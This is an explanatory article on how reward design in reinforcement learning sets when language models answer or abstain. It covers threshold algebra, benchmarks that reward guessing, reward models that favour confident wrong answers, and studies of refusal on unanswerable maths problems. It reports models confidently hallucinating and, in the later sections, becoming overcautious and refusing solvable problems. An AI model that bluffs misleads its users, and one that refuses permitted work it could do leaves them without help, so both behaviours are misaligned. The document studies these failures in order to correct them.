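# Reward design and calibrated refusal in language models trained with reinforcement learning

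## What calibrated refusal is, and how a reward sets the point of refusal

A language model shows calibrated refusal when it declines the questions it would probably get wrong and answers the rest. Models that lack it tend to fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

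The request left the model free to decline. Whether it declines depends a good deal on its training, especially reinforcement learning. In this stage, a developer has the model produce responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model can continue a document, but pretraining's objective does not train it to stop where its knowledge ends.

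In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a prompt and samples several responses, which differ because the model draws its tokens at random. A scorer gives each response a number, called the reward. The training algorithm subtracts a baseline from each reward to get that response's advantage. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely. This cycle repeats over thousands of prompts.

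Much recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm whose baseline is the average reward across a group of responses to the same prompt. Standard GRPO also divides each reward's difference from this baseline by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step called group normalisation. Many developers add a KL penalty, a term that keeps the model close to the version it started from.

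Suppose a model answers a history question four times. Two responses are right, one is wrong, and one is "I don't know". A binary reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The average reward is 0.5, so before normalisation each right answer has an advantage of +0.5, while the wrong answer and the "I don't know" each have −0.5. The update therefore discourages "I don't know" as strongly as it discourages the wrong answer.

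Rewards have two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and pick the better one; a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores responses in their place. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a program or an answer key, for instance from checking the final number of a maths solution or running tests on code. RLVR lets developers set the exact reward for "I don't know", though many never think about it and leave it at zero. Under RLHF, that reward is implicit in the raters' preferences, and quite possibly nobody knows what it is.

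### Refusing, and refusing well

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", because the model lacks the answer or because the question has none. Calibrated refusal concerns only cases like a question about a stranger's birthday, where the decision to answer depends on the chance of being right. When a request is harmful, the developer has to weigh harm against helpfulness instead. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may well have the right answer, and giving it would do more damage than giving a wrong one.

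A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Kalai and colleagues borrow the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. When a model can decline to answer, coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct.

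A model can have perfectly calibrated confidence and still refuse badly. For example, a model might face 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It is 90% confident on each easy question and would get 90 right, and 20% confident on each hard question and would get 20 right. Its confidence is the same whichever questions it declines. If it answers everything, it gets 110 right and 90 wrong, a selective accuracy of 55%, and a reader who sees only the answers cannot tell which hundred to trust. If it answers only the hard questions, as it might if the easy ones were medical and it had learned to refuse anything medical, selective accuracy drops to 20%. If it answers only the easy questions, selective accuracy is 90% at a coverage of 50%, but it gives up the 20 correct answers it would have given to hard questions.

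*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' work that *Nature* published in April 2026, gives an extreme example. A model that is wrong every time and attaches 0% confidence to each answer has a calibration error of zero.

At the opposite extreme, a model that responds to everything with "I don't know" is never wrong. Its coverage is zero, and its selective accuracy is undefined because it gives no answers. Kate Soule, who directs product management for IBM's Granite models, said of such a model in a podcast quoted by IBM Think that "it is not very useful either". A low error count therefore means little unless the coverage is also known.

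Calibrated refusal requires a model to answer when its chance of being right is above the level the situation requires, and to abstain when it is below. That level has to be set according to the harm a wrong answer could do. An invented load limit for a lift could do a great deal of damage, so a model should be more confident before stating one than before expanding an acronym, where an invented answer does little.

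### Where the reward puts the threshold

Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention earn *r*, and a wrong answer earn −λ, where λ is the error penalty. A scheme with separate scores for the three outcomes is a ternary reward. Let *q* be the probability that the model's answer to a given question is right. If the model answers, it earns 1 with probability *q* and −λ with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected reward is

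*q* − λ(1 − *q*) = (1 + λ)*q* − λ.

If it abstains, it earns *r* for certain. Answering is the better choice when (1 + λ)*q* − λ > *r*, which rearranges to

*q* > (λ + *r*) / (1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. In the common case where abstention earns no reward, *r* = 0 and the threshold is λ/(1 + λ), the form that He, He and colleagues (2026) derive in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. Here λ is the number of correct answers that one wrong answer cancels. If one wrong answer cancels three correct ones, the model has to be right three times in four to break even.

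The table covers five questions that a model might be asked. Its chance of answering correctly is 0.95 for a country's capital, 0.80 for the year of a famous battle, 0.60 for the author of a little-known novel, 0.30 for the title of an obscure scholar's dissertation, and 0.05 for the birthday of a minor politician. The middle columns give the expected reward for answering each question. An ideal model answers wherever the expected reward is above zero.

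| Penalty λ | Threshold | *q* = 0.95 | *q* = 0.80 | *q* = 0.60 | *q* = 0.30 | *q* = 0.05 | Questions answered | Expected selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 5 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.90 | 3 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −1.80 | −2.80 | 2 | 88% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −3.00 | −6.00 | −8.50 | 1 | 95% |

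The model's knowledge is the same in every row, and only the penalty for an error changes. As the penalty increases, the model goes from answering every question to answering one in five, and selective accuracy rises as coverage falls.

Selective accuracy is also above the threshold in each row, because every question answered has a probability of being correct above the threshold, so the average of those probabilities is above it too. However, a model can have selective accuracy above the threshold without refusing the right questions. With λ = 1, a model that answers all five questions has an expected accuracy of 54%, above the threshold of 50%, but its expected total score is only 0.40 points, compared with 1.70 for the ideal model.

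*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests refusal with two conditions. Among the questions a model answers, the share of correct answers must exceed the threshold. Among the questions it declines, the share it could have answered correctly must stay below the threshold. The second condition is meant to catch a model that refuses too readily. But both conditions concern averages, so the model that answered all five questions would wrongly pass at a threshold of 0.5, because its average is high enough and it declined no questions.

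Different rewards can produce the same threshold. Giving 0 for a wrong answer and 0.75 for abstaining sets the threshold at 0.75, as does a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining. In their experiments, Kalai and colleagues mostly rewarded abstention because they considered that incentive simpler to understand.

The formula also shows that penalising errors does nothing to encourage refusal if a refusal receives the same penalty. Wu and colleagues describe the usual RLVR reward as +1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one. A grader that classes every response as right or wrong will mark "I don't know" as wrong, so *r* is also −1 and the threshold is (1 − 1)/(1 + 1) = 0. If a refusal scored 0 instead, the threshold would be 0.5.

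The same algebra gives two limits. Answering a question the model could get wrong can't raise its expected reward if abstaining earns as much as a correct answer, and abstaining can't raise it if abstaining scores the same as an error. Developers choose a reward for abstaining between these limits, though not always explicitly. In its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague, and they are right, because under the formula it is compatible with every threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

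Penalising errors to control abstention predates language models. Kalai and colleagues cite C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* for this practice. The paper dealt with recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow's rule uses the same comparison, so the system classifies an input when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold set by the penalties, and otherwise rejects it.

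### Why most tests reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation for why developers did not apply this half-century-old arithmetic to language models long ago, and it starts with pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer the ones it has not seen from the ones it has. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, the model should be expected to err on at least 20% of birthday facts, even when every training document is accurate. Later stages of training therefore have to deal with these errors, and the natural way to do so is to teach the model to abstain.

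They attribute the problem to how developers measure success. Most tests count the share of questions a model gets right. In the terms used above, λ and *r* are both zero, so the threshold is zero too. However little a model knows, some answer has a non-zero chance of being correct, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. "Leaving it blank guarantees a zero," Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers, told IBM Think.

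On the 200 questions from earlier, a model that declines the hard hundred answers 90 correctly, for a score of 45%. A model with the same knowledge that answers every question, guessing when unsure, scores 55%. The second model ranks higher on the leaderboard although it makes 90 errors and the first makes only 10. If each error subtracts one point, the order reverses, with 80 points for the first model and 20 for the second. Similarly, on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made more than three times as many errors.

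Kalai and colleagues reviewed four prominent leaderboards as they stood in mid-2025 and found that nine of the ten distinct benchmarks in them give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include multiple-choice exams such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, competition mathematics, the programming test SWE-bench (where a patch passes or fails), and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of 2,500 expert-level questions). The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. An honest "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 because it does not help the user, while a fair reply with factual errors might earn 5 or 6, so WildBench may also favour bluffing over abstaining.

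Several of the ten also use language models as judges, and these judges sometimes mark a long wrong answer as correct. This favors guessing a little more, because the point depends on being marked right, and a fluent guess can be more likely to be marked right than to be right.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and HELM, one of the leaderboards behind it, has many other tests outside its main table, some of which accept "I don't know" as the correct response. The selection is still defensible, because the argument concerns the scores that people actually look at. A bigger problem is that the survey doesn't show how these scores affect training. Leaderboards don't directly change a model's parameters. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use the scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, which is very plausible, but the survey does not measure it. This problem hardly exists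 for RLVR, where the right-or-wrong grader is itself the source of the reward.

An experiment in the *Nature* version shows why developers who look only at accuracy would reject a safeguard that reduces errors. Kalai and colleagues added a simple safeguard to four frontier models, in which the model writes two independent responses and abstains if they disagree. On SimpleQA, this reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models. In one model, accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, but when the researchers deducted one point per error on the same responses, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

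Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing tests but stating the penalty for an error in each question. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, since a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the penalty formula solved for λ, so thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* version.) Some exams for humans already work this way. India's JEE, NEET and GATE use or have used penalties for wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE, and candidates know the rule before they start. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioural calibration" for a model correctly adjusting its abstentions to whatever threshold the prompt states.

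Some critics think hallucinations are inevitable and so doubt that any scoring rule can solve the problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short companion to the paper, replies that they are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. The paper supports this by describing a system that answers what it can look up in a database of known questions or compute with a calculator, and otherwise abstains. This proves that error-free systems can exist, but it is little help in building a useful model, because such a system could answer very few questions. According to IBM Think, Soule believes that hallucinations will always occur and that models will need separate verification tools as well as better benchmarks.

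A more serious difficulty, which Kalai and colleagues themselves raise, is that real users rarely specify a threshold. Someone who asks about a drug interaction does not add that a wrong answer loses nine points. A model could learn to follow stated penalties perfectly and still have no sensible policy for questions that state none.

They reply that a test with a hidden penalty has a worse problem. The right penalty depends on the user and the application, so developers would never agree on a single figure, and any hidden figure would favour models whose risk tolerance happened to match it. When the prompt includes the penalty, one model can be the best at every threshold, and nobody can complain that the grading was unfair.

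This is a convincing defence of open scoring in tests, but it does not settle what a model should do by default. An operator who builds a medical service on a model could put a threshold in the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's words. For a general-purpose assistant, somebody still has to decide how sure the model should be before it answers when nobody has told it. Kalai and colleagues partly accept this, granting that tests without a stated penalty are closer to real use. They also grant that such tests, with scores suited to the context, could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be.

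For every reward built on this derivation, the threshold is where an ideal maximiser of expected reward would switch from abstaining to answering. A trained network does not calculate *q* and compare it with λ/(1 + λ); it has whatever tendencies the updates reinforced. Those tendencies will match the formula only if the model has a usable internal signal of when it is likely to be right, training finds the best policy and not merely a better one, and the result carries over to questions outside the training set. He et al. therefore describe the rule as "idealized behavior, not an empirical guarantee".

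The four frontier models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but they fell well short of the ideal. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. Kalai and colleagues had only prompted these models. Wu and colleagues trained a model with the threshold in the prompt and the matching penalty in the reward, but its refusal rate barely changed with the threshold.

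## Human-preference rewards: GPT-4 and reward models that favour confident answers

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) includes two plots of the model's calibration, one from before post-training and one from after. Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining, including RLHF. The plots were early evidence that post-training can worsen a model's calibration while improving its answers.

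### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI made the plots with part of MMLU, an exam of four-option questions in 57 subjects. It treated the probability GPT-4 gave to each letter from A to D as the model's confidence in that option. It then grouped the options by confidence and calculated the share of each group that was correct.

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises such a plot as the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, with larger groups counting for more. The pretrained GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007, so its confidence was off by less than one percentage point on average. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as large. OpenAI also reported that RLHF did not significantly affect the model's capability, and that scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, improved a lot. The model's knowledge therefore seems to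 have stayed about the same, even though its probabilities had become a less reliable guide to whether its answers were correct.

The plots don't show whether human preferences caused this, though many people think they did. OpenAI labelled the second plot "ppo", after Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm it used. But post-training also included supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, and rule-based rewards for handling harmful requests. OpenAI published no plot from between these steps. The plots also cover only the probabilities of four letters, not the sentences that a person using a chat model reads. GPT-4 could have said "I'm not sure" at the right moments even if its letter probabilities were badly calibrated, or the reverse.

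### How a preference reward can raise confidence

A reward can inflate a model's probabilities even if raters don't prefer confident answers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, point out that reinforcement learning encourages a model to put its probability on the most preferred answer, whereas calibration requires probabilities that match how often each answer is right. Suppose a model gives one option 60% and another 40%, and the first is right in 60% of such cases. The model is calibrated, but it would get more reward by always choosing the first option. Training therefore pushes that option's probability towards 100%, although it is still right only 60% of the time. A KL penalty limits this increase. The same inflation can occur with a binary reward that involves no human judgement.

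Preferences add a separate problem when people like assured wording. In the usual formula for training a reward model, its scores *R* imply that people choose response *a* over response *b* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ))).

Only the difference between the two scores matters, and nothing in the formula refers to the truth.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the correct answer is 1902. One response is "It opened in 1887." The other is "I'm not sure, but it may have opened in 1887." Both give the wrong year, but the hedged one gives the user a reason to check. A rater who doesn't know the date can only compare the wording. If 60% of raters choose the confident response, the reward model will learn to score it about 0.41 higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If reinforcement learning then samples these two responses and uses their average score as the baseline, the confident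 response has an advantage of about +0.2 and the hedged one about −0.2. The update therefore makes the confident wrong answer more likely, without teaching the model the correct date.

If raters mark down hedging equally on correct and incorrect answers, training pushes the model to sound confident in both cases, and its wording no longer distinguishes what it knows from what it guesses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists this "confidence bias" among the common errors in preference data and suggests fact-checking, expert labels and grounding in retrieved documents as remedies.

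### Whether people mark down uncertainty

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested the example's assumption that raters prefer assurance. They used four public preference datasets, including OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data, and counted expressions of uncertainty ("perhaps it's") and certainty ("I'm sure it's") in the texts that annotators chose and rejected. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The annotators tended to prefer plain statements to both hedged and emphatically confident ones.

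The difference in hedging is only about half a percentage point, and answer quality could explain it, because writers and models may hedge more when they know less. Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project that had learned from these datasets. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of X?" followed only by an opening phrase like "I think it's", so answer quality could not affect the scores. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. Reward models normally score full responses, not fragments, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the order matches the annotators' choices, and the penalty for hedging is large.

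This ordering fits how chat models behaved in 2023. Zhou and colleagues asked nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models 284 MMLU questions. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers expressed any certainty or uncertainty. Across the prompts that asked for reasoning, a statement of certainty, or both, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed uncertainty. Only 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct. If a model has to express one or the other, expressing certainty lowers its reward less than expressing doubt.

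They also compared models from different stages of training, which cannot be done from the GPT-4 plots. In the GPT-3 family, the pretrained and supervised versions expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the RLHF version expressed certainty more often. LLaMA-2 showed the same reversal between its pretrained and chat versions, although the chat versions had gone through both supervised training and RLHF.

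Rewarding plain statements may be harmful because readers tend to rely on them, even though they claim no particular confidence. In an experiment with 25 participants and difficult questions about capital cities, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements of certainty. When the response expressed uncertainty, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

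### Changing the reward

If reward models cause overconfidence, correcting them should reduce it. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the best evidence on this question because it tested that prediction directly.

They began with pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test of reward models in which one response in each pair is known to be better. To each response they attached a confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), after a prompt explaining the scale. The models they tested included ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model for PPO, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, which learned from preference pairs through Direct Preference Optimization and can itself serve as a reward model. Both consistently gave a response a higher reward with a high confidence score than with a low one, whether it was the better or the worse response in its pair. When the worse response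 had the high confidence score and the better one had the low score, the models picked the worse response much more often than before.

Leng and colleagues then changed the reward in two ways. In PPO-M, they trained an existing reward model further, so that it scored good responses higher with high confidence and bad responses higher with low confidence. In PPO-C, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its output. They removed the stated confidence from the response, obtained a score *R* for what remained, and computed

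reward = *R* + 2(*R* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5),

where *m* is a running average of recent scores and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. For a response one point below average, the signs are reversed. Neither method needs an answer key. PPO-M takes its good and bad responses from existing preference pairs, while PPO-C compares the reward model's score for a response with the running average.

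The table gives the ECE of Llama3-8B's stated confidence when it answered without writing out its reasoning. The two columns headed "Confidence prompts" matter most because only the reward model differed between them. The training prompts were the same, and some of them asked for a confidence score.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Standard PPO | Confidence prompts, original reward model | Confidence prompts, corrected reward model (PPO-M) | Adjusted reward (PPO-C) |
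|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| MMLU professional subjects | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |

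Correcting the reward model lowered the error on all six tests, and did so again with Mistral-7B, the other model in the study. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias contributes to overconfidence. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Llama3-8B scored about the same with the corrected reward model (8.05) as with standard PPO (8.00).

Leng and colleagues' evidence that standard PPO worsens the calibration of stated confidence is weaker than they suggest. For Llama3-8B, calibration error fell on four of the six tests. For Mistral-7B, it rose on five, but by less than 0.02 each time. This is probably because the standard PPO prompts never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had no stated confidence to reward too highly. When some prompts did ask for a score, training with the original reward model produced higher error than standard PPO on five of Llama3-8B's six tests.

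A model that refuses below some level of confidence also needs to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, which lower calibration error does not guarantee. Leng and colleagues measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On CommonsenseQA, Llama3-8B scored 0.59 before reinforcement learning, 0.51 with the original reward model and confidence prompts, 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.58 with PPO-C. PPO-M and PPO-C mostly lowered the model's confidence towards its average accuracy and did little to help it tell which answers were wrong.

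Another flaw in the PPO-C formula is that the adjustment is linear in *s*. Suppose a response has a 60% chance of scoring one point above average and a 40% chance of scoring one point below. The expected adjustment is 0.4(*s* − 0.5), which is highest at *s* = 1, so the best policy is to claim complete certainty. A proper scoring rule would instead give the highest expected reward for stating 60%.

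### Confidence in words and in probabilities

Tian and colleagues found that confidence from RLHF models can be more trustworthy than the GPT-4 plots had led some people to believe. They compared two measures of confidence in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. The first was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, an estimate of the model's own probability. The second was the probability the model stated when asked to give one with its answer. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science questions from SciQ and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA.

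For GPT-4, stating a probability reduced the ECE from 0.078 to 0.024 on TriviaQA, from 0.219 to 0.201 on SciQ and from 0.445 to 0.350 on TruthfulQA. Asking for four possible answers with a probability for each lowered it further, to 0.056 on SciQ and 0.198 on TruthfulQA. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 improved similarly. Claude 1 was largely an exception, as its stated confidence was worse calibrated than its sampled probabilities on SciQ and TruthfulQA when it gave a single answer. Llama-2-70B-Chat improved less consistently.

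These results do not contradict Leng and colleagues. Tian and colleagues compared two ways of reading confidence from the same finished model, whereas Leng's group compared models trained with different rewards. Stated confidence can be the better of the two readings and still be worse than it would have been with an unbiased reward. Outsiders could not check whether this happened in most of these commercial models, because they had no access to a version from before RLHF.

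Tian and colleagues also report a figure that is more useful for refusal, the area under the curve of selective accuracy against coverage, which is high when a model's most confident answers are also its most accurate. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 scored 0.950 with sampled probabilities and 0.937 with a single stated probability. The sampled probabilities already ranked the answers well, and asking GPT-4 to state a probability mainly improved the scale. A developer can compensate for a bad scale by changing the refusal threshold, for example from 75% to 95%, as long as the ranking is sound. On TruthfulQA, the sampled probabilities ranked the answers poorly, and stating a probability raised the area from 0.462 to 0.622.

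All of this required a prompt that asked for a probability. Most users don't ask for one, and the reward model shaped the wording of the answers they get.

### Reward models in 2026

Some newer reward models still have the bias, although developers have known about it for several years. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and found it in all of them. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth came from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou's group had tested.

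According to Fein and colleagues, a good reward model that can judge a question should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. They took questions from four benchmarks and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five reward models they tested significantly favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones, reversing the last two places in that ranking. Hedging the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

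The bias was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged each reward model's internal activations for hedged answers and for direct ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. After the change, the reward models still favoured direct answers on questions they had judged correctly, but favoured hedged answers on questions they had got wrong.

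That is close to what calibrated refusal needs, but the reward now depends on the reward model's knowledge, while the decision to hedge should depend on the chat model's. A chat model trained this way could learn to hedge on facts it has right because the reward model's uncertainty about them is high. Fein and colleagues did not train any chat models with the corrected rewards, so it isn't known how often this would happen. Fein's, Leng's and Zhou's groups, using different methods, tested only hedged answers. None measured the reward for a plain "I don't know", which is the *r* that sets the threshold for refusing.

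## Right-or-wrong rewards and the loss of refusal on unanswerable questions

In RLVR, "I don't know" usually gets the same zero reward as a wrong answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) measured how this affects refusal on mathematics problems that have no answer.

### Mathematics problems with something missing

They started with DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems, mostly from competitions, and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some of them to be unanswerable. The prompt listed five methods: deleting a key fact, making one vague, adding an unrealistic condition, changing the question to one about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question. o3-mini chose the method and could leave a problem unchanged if none suited it. They called the resulting dataset Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM).

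In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting from 1, and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The answer is 7, erased from the numbers 1 to 69. The SUM version omits the condition that the numbers start from 1. Erasing 7 still fits, but so does erasing 37 from the numbers 27 to 44. After standard training, a model assumed for no reason that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. When trained with SUM problems, the same model identified the starting point and the count as unknown and answered "I don't know".

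Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 300 rewrites and judged 87% of o3-mini's to be properly unanswerable, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. About 13% of the "unanswerable" training problems were therefore faulty, and some of those still had an answer that the grader would mark as wrong. The two researchers agreed only moderately, even after discussing their differences, which shows how hard it can be to tell whether an olympiad problem is solvable. The test set consisted of 246 problems that humans had verified.

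Song and colleagues trained four models with PPO: Qwen2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned version, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

Refusal rates fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP, a human-written set of word problems, before training and 8% afterwards. According to the abstract, training can reduce refusal rates by more than 80%. This must be a relative reduction, because the models' average refusal rates were only about 20% or less before training.

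Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems. The table compares standard training with training on this mixture. SelfAware is a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. The last row gives the average accuracy on five tests of solvable problems.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
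|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on UMWP | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 79% |
| Refusals on SelfAware | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 16% → 35% | 1% → 70% |
| Refusals on SUM | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 75% |
| Accuracy on solvable problems | 53% → 50% | 53% → 50% | 49% → 47% | 34% → 32% |

Three of the models went from almost never refusing unanswerable questions to refusing most of them, while their accuracy fell by two to four points on average. Accuracy fell most on AMC23, a test of 40 competition problems, with drops of 3 to 10 points. On MATH-500, three of the four models lost no accuracy.

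### The reward rule and the choice of problems

Standard training discourages refusal through both its reward rule and its choice of problems. A developer can change either one without changing the other.

On a solvable problem, a binary reward never scores an abstention higher than a guess. When some of the sampled responses are correct, the update makes abstaining less likely. When none are correct, they all score 0, and an algorithm that uses the group average as its baseline makes no update. Training on solvable problems can therefore make "I don't know" less likely, but not more likely.

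The choice of training problems matters because a grader could treat "I don't know" as the correct response to an unanswerable problem, but standard training includes no such problems, so the model never loses points by attempting an answer. When it later gets a problem with a missing fact, it has had extensive practice at producing numbers but none at declining to answer.

Song and colleagues used one reward rule throughout, which gave 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem, 1 for "I don't know" on an unanswerable problem, and 0 for everything else. When all the problems were solvable, "I don't know" could never earn a reward. The 10% experiment changed the choice of problems but not the rule, so "I don't know" on a solvable problem still earned nothing. A developer could instead keep only solvable problems and deduct points for errors, which would make abstaining worthwhile whenever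 the model was likely to be wrong.

Calibrated refusal requires a model both to notice when a question is defective and to decline a sound question whose answer it doesn't know, such as the date of Kalai's birthday. The experiment rewards only the first, which limits what we can learn from it.

Song and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. Their main evidence is the rise in refusals on SelfAware, whose questions have little to do with mathematics. But a model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% on their version of SelfAware, and all five of their tests of solvable problems were mathematical, so they didn't measure how often these models would decline an ordinary factual question.

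### How many unanswerable problems to include

A little algebra shows why the proportion matters. Suppose a model judges that a problem has a probability *u* of being unanswerable, and that it would solve the problem with probability *q* if it were solvable. Under Song and colleagues' rule, refusing earns *u* on average and answering earns (1 − *u*)*q*. Refusing is better when

*u* / (1 − *u*) > *q*.

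If the model can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, *u* is the share of unanswerable problems in training. With 10% unanswerable, it should refuse when *q* is below 0.11. With 30%, the cut-off rises to 0.43, and with 50% it reaches 1, so the model should refuse everything it is not certain to solve. A model that can spot missing information is much less affected, but a larger share of unanswerable problems still pushes it towards refusing whenever it is unsure whether a problem is sound.

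When half the problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 95% of unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on solvable ones fell from about 55% to 45%. Llama's accuracy fell from 36% to 25%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy stayed between 50% and 53% at every proportion of unanswerable problems, so it was probably better at telling them from solvable ones. Replacing 1% of the problems with unanswerable ones had almost no effect on any of the models.

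The results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B are harder to explain. A 10% share had little effect, but at 30% the model refused about 90% of unanswerable questions and lost hardly any accuracy. It could evidently learn to distinguish the problems, so the weak result at 10% has some other cause. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model samples, and at 10% it may have sampled "I don't know" too rarely.

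An experiment with search agents, which look up information over several steps before answering, supports this explanation. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with a binary reward to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They varied the share of unanswerable questions in the training data from 0% to 30% and tested the agents on three standard question-answering benchmarks.

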